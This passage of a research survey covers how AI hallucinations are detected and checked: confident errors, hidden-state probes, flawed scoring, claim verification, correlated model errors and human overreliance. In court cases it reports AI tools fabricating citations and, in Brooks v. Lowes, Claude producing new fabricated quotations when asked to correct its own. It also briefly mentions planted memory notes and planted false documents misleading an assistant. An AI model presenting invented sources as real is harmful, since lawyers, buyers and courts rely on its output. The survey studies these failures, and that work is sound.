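Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. They first selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then reworded the prompts around them. One prompt was written in the voice of a child who needed help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. They collected the questions that the model now got wrong and measured its certainty in three ways,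 including semantic entropy.

The threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" was the one that best divided right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still classed as certain. The problem was worse in models with further training to follow instructions. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had one above 0.9.

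The certain errors in the child's setting and the students' setting fell on the same questions more often than they would by chance, so they were not just noise. For Llama on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions with a certain error in either setting had one in both, compared with about 4% for equally large random selections of errors.

Simhi and colleagues chose prompts that induce errors and tested open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the 10–40% is not an estimate for ordinary use. They also left out errors that come from a model having learned something false. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is. Errors made with certainty call for different checks depending on whether the model has the knowledge. If it does, a plainer version of the question may bring out the right answer, as it did by design in Simhi and colleagues'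 experiment. A model that learned the wrong warranty period in training will probably repeat it however the buyer words the question.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested repeated sampling on answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. Checking each answer against ten new samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, hardly better than guessing. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across all ten samples. The test is harsh because it excludes the hesitant answers that sampling is good at catching, but it is relevant to a buyer who already distrusts those answers and needs help with the confident ones.

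### Reading the model's internal activity

While a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in it, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is high for text that is wrong and low for text that is right.

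Detecting wrong answers from a model's behaviour requires labelled examples of both correct and wrong answers. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting hallucinations from correct examples alone is equivalent to identifying an unknown language from its sentences, a classical problem known to be hard. Reliable detection becomes possible in principle when the examples also include labelled errors.

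Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. To get labels, they had models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet looked up each name, date or citation on the web and marked whether it found support. They trained the probes for their two main models, both versions of Llama, on about 25,000 labelled answers.

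They tried two kinds of probe. The linear probe uses the formula above and leaves the model unchanged. The adapted probe also adds small trainable components to the model's layers. These improve detection but can alter what the model writes, so training has to limit the changes. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
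| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematics questions were not in the training data, so the good scores on them suggest that the probes learned something more general than a list of suspicious names. The mathematics result is especially surprising because most of the errors in it are not invented names.

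An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. On LongFact, the adapted probe caught 72% of the invented items when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 10% of the genuine ones. Feldman's first brief cited 60 cases, of which 14 did not exist. At these rates, a probe would have flagged about ten of the 14, along with about five of the real cases, and missed the other four invented ones. That would have been a useful warning, but Feldman would still have needed to look the cases up.

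The automated labelling was also imperfect. In a check with planted errors, it detected 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. The probes target things that don't exist, so they are less suited to errors about real things, such as a brief that cites a real case for a rule that does not appear in it. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

Running a trained linear probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Most of the expense is in labelling the training data. Access is a bigger obstacle for a buyer, since the company that runs a commercial model normally keeps its hidden states private. A buyer can instead run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. When Obeso and colleagues did this with their five models, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model was probed on its own text.

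Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite ranking. Their trained detector, a classifier on the model's last hidden state, scored 0.687, while semantic entropy scored 0.790. The detector did even worse on questions unlike its training data. The amount and kind of training data may explain the detector's lower scores, since they trained it on 400 examples from each question set. Obeso and colleagues' probes also did worse when the training data didn't match the task. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

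*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states, so there is no need to sample ten answers. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient* found an AUROC of only 0.72 for such a probe, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy itself. The probe's training target is also zero whenever the model repeats the same wrong answer ten times, so I expect it to miss these consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

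A service can use a probe to stop the model mid-answer and return "I don't know". Obeso and colleagues tried this with SimpleQA, the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, a larger share of its attempted answers were right. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider too great a loss for practical use.

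### Some of the progress was in the scoring

Researchers must decide which answers are wrong before they can calculate an AUROC. Many did this with ROUGE, a program that measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. A common rule is to count an answer as wrong if it scores below 0.3.

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the model's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, and recall is 1 because the answer contains the whole reference. The score combines the two as

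2 · (1/6) · 1 / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29,

which makes a correct answer count as a hallucination. A shorter answer, "It is Paris", would score 0.5 and pass. The rule thus tends to mark long answers as wrong, and any detector that responds to length gets credit for agreeing with it.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six methods of detecting wrong answers on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, grading the answers first with ROUGE and then with GPT-4o-mini. On 200 answers chosen to include many disagreements between the two graders, three human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini much more often than with ROUGE. The largest drop was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one set of questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini, only slightly better than guessing. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the higher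 score the drop is 31%.

Semantic entropy held up better, with its average AUROC rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. The criticism also doesn't apply to Farquhar and colleagues' main results, because the researchers used GPT-4 to compare each sentence-length answer with the reference and checked a sample of these comparisons by hand.

Wrong answers tended to be longer, so the researchers tested the average length of the ten samples as a detector. The paper presents length as a rival to semantic entropy, and in a comparison where the prompt included worked examples, length matched or beat it in two of the six combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy still scored higher on average, at 0.773 against 0.721 for Llama and 0.732 against 0.713 for Mistral, but these are small gains for the extra work of grouping answers by meaning.

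Probes may have benefited from flawed tests as well. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a popular benchmark, while sampling methods scored close to 0.5. HaluEval supplies a right and a wrong answer to each question, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that the wrong ones tend to be longer. A probe could use that difference without detecting anything about truth. Semantic entropy is calculated from the model's own answers to the question. If the test used both supplied answers, they would get the same entropy, and the AUROC would necessarily be 0.5.

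In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined this kind of problem using 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six collections of questions or texts. A simple program that only compared texts, with no access to the model, got nearly perfect scores on widely used benchmarks. Once they controlled for such artefacts, most established methods performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on the models' upper layers, one of which Hussain and Kantarcioglu had designed. Probes therefore seem to detect something real, though they would probably score below 0.997 without the artefacts.

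Semantic entropy's score thus depends heavily on who tests it and how. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.825 for its own detector, which combines 31 signals, on the same benchmark. An organisation that wants to use one of these methods should test it on its own questions and have people judge which answers are right.

### Recommendations with no known right answer

All these scores assume that a right answer exists and that somebody can find it. For a question such as which of two suppliers to choose, there may be none. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose asking instead how widely a recommendation holds. They call this its epistemic warrant and distinguish four levels:

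- **No Warrant:** the recommendation has no support in the situation the user asked about.
- **Conditional Warrant:** it has support there, but not in every reasonable narrower case.
- **Basic Warrant:** it also holds in all reasonable narrower cases, but not in every reasonable broader or related one.
- **Strong Warrant:** it holds in all of them.

Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it from the model's behaviour with a "reliance certificate", which consists of four tiers of tests. These tests could be applied, for example, to an assistant's recommendation of supplier A over supplier B for a company's factories.

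| Tier | What the software changes | Example | Level if the recommendation first reverses here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | B named before A, or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
| T2 | The situation, to a narrower one | Factories on the coast | Conditional |
| T3 | The situation, to a broader or related one | All the company's buildings | Basic |

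A recommendation that never reverses gets Strong Warrant. A recommendation fails a tier if it reverses even once, and passing a later tier can't make up for that. In Vardi and Sedoc's main implementation, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the variations, on average about four for T1 and eight each for T2 and T3. With the original question and its ten repetitions, that makes about 31 queries per recommendation.

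To test the certificate without right answers to check against, Vardi and Sedoc looked for patterns that a good measure of warrant should show. They gave 100 two-option questions to seven models and, separately, to people, with about 21 people answering each question. People should agree more when the warrant is higher, because fewer of them will be thinking of a special case in which the other option is better. Warrant and agreement were positively associated for all seven models, and the association was statistically significant for six. It remained after they controlled for question difficulty, measured by how long people took to answer. The certificates also contained information about human agreement that the models' stated confidence did not.

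For a second test, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions, each meant to have a particular level of warrant. For all six models tested, the average level the certificates assigned never fell as the experts' level increased, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five.

### Why stability is not correctness

Vardi and Sedoc are right to keep warrant separate from correctness, because a fault that affects every query equally produces no reversals. If the assistant recommends A because it learned A's old price in training, it may do so ten times out of ten, in any wording, for coastal factories and for all the company's buildings, and the certificate will read Strong Warrant. The same can happen if the assistant's memory contains a planted note that A is a trusted supplier, or the buyer's own preference for A.

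Human agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right either. People can share a misconception, and models learn from what people write, so a model and a crowd may agree because both relied on the same mistaken source.

The certificate also differs from warrant as Vardi and Sedoc define it. They leave "support" undefined and infer it from whether the model keeps its preference. For epistemic integrity, the support that matters is evidence outside the answer, and none of the four tiers uses such evidence. The certificate is based on only a few of the possible variations. If a recommendation fails in one in ten narrower cases, a random sample of eight has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of including no failures.

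The buyer learns more when the recommendation changes than when it stays the same. If the assistant switches from supplier A to supplier B when the software only swaps their order, the buyer can disregard the recommendation without knowing which supplier is better. If it switches only for factories on the coast, the buyer knows to ask both suppliers, before signing, how their pumps cope with salt water.

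## Can outside evidence reveal a wrong answer?

Outside evidence can expose errors that a model makes consistently, provided that the checker finds the right evidence and reads it correctly. For example, a model that gives the same wrong warranty period ten times looks reliable, but checking the manufacturer's warranty terms can reveal the error.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Anyone can look up one warranty period, but a long report may contain hundreds of statements to check. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual way to automate this checking. A language model splits the text into short claims, search software looks for evidence on each one, and a verifier, often another language model, labels each claim "supported" or "not supported". The system then combines the labels into a verdict on the whole text.

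Sewon Min and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, FActScore, in 2023. It scores a text by the share of its claims that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE followed in 2024 and searched the web instead. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes SAFE as using a language model to write search queries for every claim and judge from the results whether the claim is supported.

Suppose an assistant gives a buyer this paragraph: "Supplier A opened in 1998 and makes its pumps in Denmark. Its P40 pump has a three-year warranty and a drinking-water certificate, so it is the best choice for your plant." A checker might handle it as follows.

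| Claim | What the search returns | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opened in 1998 | The entry in the company register | Supported | Nothing |
| A makes its pumps in Denmark | A magazine article from 2019 | Supported | A has since moved its factory |
| The P40 has a three-year warranty | A brochure that promises three years on the motor | Supported | The rest of the pump has one year |
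| The P40 has a drinking-water certificate | Nothing | Not supported | The certificate exists, but search engines can't read the register |
| The P40 is the best choice for the plant | A dealer's page that calls it the best choice for any plant | Supported | This is advertising |

The paragraph scores 80%, although only the first verdict is right. The score counts every claim equally, so the assistant could raise it by adding more facts like the opening year. A later system, VeriScore, tries to extract only claims that someone could verify, which should exclude the recommendation at the end. The recommendation would then go unchecked, even though it is the claim the buyer will act on.

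Splitting is the most dependable step. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, which can happen when a claim begins with "it" and the search software cannot identify what "it" refers to. Even an accurate split can lose the connection between claims, such as the "so" in the assistant's paragraph, and a weak inference then goes unchecked.

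Whether splitting helps depends on the evidence that comes with each smaller claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 smaller claims. Splitting improved a model's verdicts on the rumours when each smaller claim came with passages that annotators had picked for it. When every smaller claim came with the same complete set of articles, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. The first setup is harder to build because people had to pick the passages.

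### Finding the evidence and judging it

A verifier can do worse with evidence than without it. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge two small sets of claims using the same prompt but three different supplies of evidence.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims), accuracy | ClimateCheck (55 claims), accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Found by a search program | 38.1% | 60.0% |
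| Supplied with the benchmark | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The search program used an old technique, ranking documents by the words they shared with the claim and giving more weight to rare words. A better search engine should do less harm. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, so Opus may have remembered some verdicts from its training. Since "not enough evidence" was a possible verdict, some of the errors in the middle row may have been sensible responses to useless documents. Still, all three rows used the same model, so a strong verifier doesn't make up for a poor search.

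When a search finds nothing, the claim may be false or merely obscure. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects in encyclopedia articles that language models had written from their training alone. As the subjects became more remote from the starting point, the share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56%. The share that it contradicted stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. These figures don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model did not assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that outside evidence didn't cover what the model knew. Contradicting a false claim also takes a source, so invented details about a subject nobody has written about will be unverifiable too. Kalai and colleagues' work on rarely mentioned facts gives a reason to expect more errors about obscure subjects.

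Verifiers also disagree about evidence they do have. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions from comments on Reddit. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, and a general language model flagged 11.0%. Both flagged only 8.7%. The paper reasonably treats that overlap as a cautious indication that some claims lack support, but the true rate could be lower because both verifiers can wrongly flag the same claim. Both found more unsupported claims in finance than in any other subject, so the comparison between subjects may be more trustworthy than either overall rate.

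A buyer is better off if the checker keeps the passages it used to reach its verdicts. *GauntletScore* (2026) calls a checker auditable when someone can trace each verdict to the stored answers and source passages that produced it. With that record, the buyer could read the brochure and see that the three years apply only to the motor.

### A faithful summary of a false source

Groundedness is the degree to which a given source supports an output, whether or not the source is true. A summary of the pump maker's website is fully grounded if it repeats the false claim that the pump lasts ten years, and ungrounded if it gives the true lifespan of five years.

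Groundedness is popular with benchmark developers because they can measure it using only the document and the output, without finding out what is true. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), for example, tests long answers against a document in the prompt. *GauntletScore* reports that on Vectara's leaderboard, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026, even though they were given the source document. Some of what the models added may have been true. A statement that Lyon is in France, for example, is ungrounded if the document doesn't say so.

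A high "factuality" score may therefore reflect several abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports separate scores for groundedness, answers from memory, answers found by searching and answers about images, then averages the four. A buyer who wants summaries of contracts should look at the groundedness score, because a model's average could rise just from better answers about images.

### Three levels of citation check

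A citation can pass or fail at three levels:

1. The source exists.
2. The citation describes it correctly, including its name, date, location and any quoted words.
3. The source supports the claim.

In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a case in the Southern District of New York, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein decided which of a lawyer's faulty citations to call fabricated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces his distinctions. He included cases that nobody could find by name and citations that led to an unrelated case, and he fined the lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, $2,500 for these. He left out real cases that supported her point but had the wrong volume or page number, and otherwise correct citations with the wrong case name. Both of these kinds fail only at the second level. He also left out real cases on the right topic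 whose holding (what the court decided) she had "completely mischaracterized", though he called such citations grossly misleading and perhaps deserving of sanctions.

Lindsay claimed to have checked her citations by hand against legal databases. Gorenstein did not believe her, because such a check would have instantly exposed every fabricated one. Checking whether a brief mischaracterises a holding takes longer. Someone has to read the opinion, work out which parts decided the case and compare them with the sentence in the brief, and two competent lawyers may disagree about the result. A count of fabricated citations, such as Gorenstein's, therefore omits mischaracterised holdings, which are harder to find.

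A Delaware case shows how a correction can make an error harder to find. In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* filed a brief with fabricated quotations from an AI tool. After the other side pointed them out, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false statements about what the cases held. For example, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) notes that the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti*, for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about using a company's money for personal benefit, but that idea does not appear in it. Readers can check a quotation by searching the opinion for the words, but without exact wording to search for,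 they have to go through the whole opinion.

According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the court rejected the argument that it was enough for the cited cases to be real. In November it imposed a $2,500 fine on the partner who had signed the brief and who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI.

An opponent with a strong motive to find such errors may also miss them or not report them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a company's motion where the cited authority did not support the point, came from an irrelevant jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The other side's lawyers had flagged only one, a nonexistent quotation, which is the kind of error a text search can confirm.

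### Calculations, code and proofs

Some claims can be checked without any document. Suppose pump A costs $1,100 and uses $300 of electricity a year, while pump B costs $1,000 and uses $320. The assistant says that A is cheaper over ten years. An ordinary program can confirm this:

A: 1,100 + 10 · 300 = $4,100

B: 1,000 + 10 · 320 = $4,200

The program has no bias toward plausible numbers, so its result is much better evidence about the arithmetic than a second answer from the assistant would be. But the program computed a formula that somebody chose, and that formula may not answer the buyer's question about which pump is cheaper for the factory. If A lasts only five years, the factory will need two of them, A will cost 2 · 1,100 + 3,000 = $5,200, and the recommendation was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

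Running code has a similar limit. Suppose a contract gives a discount on orders of more than 100 pumps, and a model writes a program to calculate the price. The model misreads the condition as "100 or more", then writes a test in which an order of exactly 100 gets the discount. The program passes because it and the test contain the same misreading. A test can catch this error only if its expected result comes from somewhere else, such as an old invoice.

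A formal proof covers every case, not just a few examples. Mathematicians and engineers write these proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from fixed rules, however fluent or confident an AI model sounds. If the proof assistant works correctly, an accepted proof leaves almost no doubt that the formal statement follows from its assumptions.

The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what the user asked. Suppose a company wants proof that its software never accepts orders for more pumps than it has in stock. A model might write the requirement as

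stock − orders ≥ 0,

with both quantities as natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from zero up. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement is then true for any stock and any orders, and its proof is valid but tells the company nothing. The company needed a proof that orders ≤ stock. No proof assistant can detect the mistake, because it never sees the question in the company's words, so somebody who understands both versions has to compare them. Even a proof of the right statement would concern the numbers in the database, which may differ from the number of pumps on the shelf.

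### Asking another model

For claims that no program can settle, people often ask a second AI system. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If two checkers each miss a share q of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss

q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

of the errors. With q = 10%, independent checkers (ρ = 0) jointly miss 1%. Checkers that always fail together (ρ = 1) jointly miss 10%, so the second one adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%, more than five times what a buyer who assumed independence would expect.

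*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, with mostly ten options per question, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Part of the excess is probably due to wrong options that would tempt anyone. Whatever the cause, a buyer who takes agreement between models as confirmation is misled when they choose the same wrong answer.

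Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on errors more often, but choosing another company's model doesn't guarantee independence. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but this pattern gives no reason to expect that progress alone will make models more independent.

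The correlation also distorts grading. When one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated the effect on hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants from their CVs, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If every firm had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Weak applicants should do badly everywhere, so not all of the difference is error. But if one firm's model misjudges an applicant's CV, the next firm's model may misjudge it too.

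More recent evidence suggests pairing a model with a different kind of checker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to their sources. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 claims that people had judged untraceable, and all 19 pointed to the wrong source. The researchers also built an ordinary program that matched each number and its context with entries in the source material. On claims held back for testing, 91 of the 102 that Opus accepted were traceable, compared with 51 of the 52 that both Opus and the program accepted.

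Requiring both checkers to agree increased precision but reduced coverage, because it left out 40 traceable claims that Opus alone had accepted. The checkers were also not fully independent. The program's search selected the entries that Opus checked, so neither checker could find the right entry if the search missed it.

A check is least independent when the same model is asked to repair its own work. In *Brooks v. Lowes*, a Louisiana case, a lawyer named Mr. Wilkins had Claude correct its fabricated quotations. A law clerk had checked the first draft, but Claude's corrections were new text, and nobody checked them until the judge did. The judge fined Mr. Wilkins $1,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

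Telling a model that a quotation is false does not give it the true one. If Claude did not have the court opinions in its context, it could only generate more text that resembled a quotation from them. A safer instruction would have been to check each opinion for the quoted words with an ordinary text search and delete the quotation if they weren't there. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will make the final check of every citation and quotation.

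### When an AI wrote the confirming page

A web search can return one model's mistake as evidence for the same mistake by another. Suppose a language model writes a comparison of pumps that wrongly says the P40 has a three-year warranty on the whole pump, and a website publishes it. Later the buyer's assistant makes the same claim, and its fact-checker searches the web, finds the comparison and marks the claim as supported. This circular confirmation can happen even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

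The comparison page can contain the same error as the assistant's answer without being copied from it. Two models can make the same false claim because they both learned it from the same old brochure. A filter that removes duplicate text would then find nothing to remove.

One can calculate what such a page is worth from its likelihood ratio, which is the chance that it would say "three years" if that were true, divided by the chance that it would say so if it were false. Suppose the buyer starts with even odds. If the manufacturer's warranty terms are right 99% of the time, and their rare mistakes always give three years when the true period is two and two when it is three, the ratio is

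0.99/0.01 = 99,

which raises the probability to 99%. But if a model wrote the comparison from its training and would have said "three years" in either case, the ratio is 1/1, and the probability stays at 50%.

The calculation also shows that AI authorship alone doesn't make a page worthless. The page's value as evidence depends on whether its author, human or machine, had any access to the fact. A model that read the current warranty terms and summarised them correctly has produced useful evidence.

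It is often hard to tell from a page whether a language model wrote it. *LLMPEDIA* presents its articles as the work of language models, so a developer can exclude its website from a fact-checker's search. Many other sites carry no such label. Restricting the search to pages from before chatbots became common would remove most text written by language models, but it would also remove the current warranty terms. The buyer can instead trace the claim back from page to page. If the comparison links to the manufacturer's terms, the buyer can read those and ignore the comparison. If it gives no source, finding it should not make the buyer more confident.

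## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

People accept many wrong answers from AI systems, which is called overreliance, and reject some right ones, which is called underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
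| The AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Two rates summarise the table: the share r of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and the share d of its wrong answers that the person rejects. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, calculate such rates only from cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the two answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

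If an AI is right a share a of the time, and each question has only two possible answers, the person's final accuracy is

a · r + (1 − a) · d.

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and a buyer who uses it accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The buyer then judges 0.8 · 0.85 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 80% of the answers correctly. A new version of the assistant is right 95% of the time. The buyer now rarely sees an error and becomes less careful, accepting 98% of the right answers and rejecting only 20% of the wrong ones. The buyer's accuracy rises to 0.95 · 0.98 + 0.05 · 0.2 ≈ 94%, even though the buyer catches a smaller share of the errors.

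A company that tracks only average accuracy would see an improvement. But if a dishonest supplier plants a false document and the assistant relies on it, the buyer now has an 80% chance of accepting the result, up from 40%.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with an automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments contradicted them. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Later experiments also found the reverse, "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer less than its record justifies.

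Training in the use of AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

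Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in gave average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% to the group with error-free advice and 73.3% to the group whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

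Those averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses in those cases was about 29 points, and the physicians still chose correctly about six times in ten. So they caught, or never followed, much of the bad advice.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. Doctors would also normally see errors in far fewer than half of their cases. The physicians might therefore have been more suspicious than usual, in which case rare errors would be even harder to catch.

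### Puzzles that anyone could check

A physician may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong diagnosis, but people also adopt wrong answers they could check in their heads. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say it costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10.

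In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI's advice was right. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI more and among those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard.

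In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%. Because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't show whether the bonus, the feedback or both helped.

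### The disappearing "I don't know"

AI advice seems to make people much less willing to decline questions they can't answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in text online, so the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

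In one of the experiments, with 812 people, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Average confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

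With money at stake, participants consulted the AI a little less and got more answers right, but hardly anyone went back to saying "I don't know". In a later experiment, participants with money at stake were reminded of it before every question. They declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time when it was available. With AI available and no money at stake, participants declined 2% of the time. When the AI's advice appeared automatically, as summaries do above search results, and no money was at stake, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1%.

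Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, the effect can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. If a chatbot had usually been right when they used it before, it was reasonable to follow it here. Their confidence is harder to defend, since it more than doubled on trivia questions they couldn't check.

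### Learning from experience

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which assistants to distrust. Participants discussed five difficult two-option questions with an AI assistant, one after another. For the first four, the researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then measured how often it persuaded people on the fifth.

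When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. When nobody told them the answers, the assistant persuaded them 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive when people don't learn the answers. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

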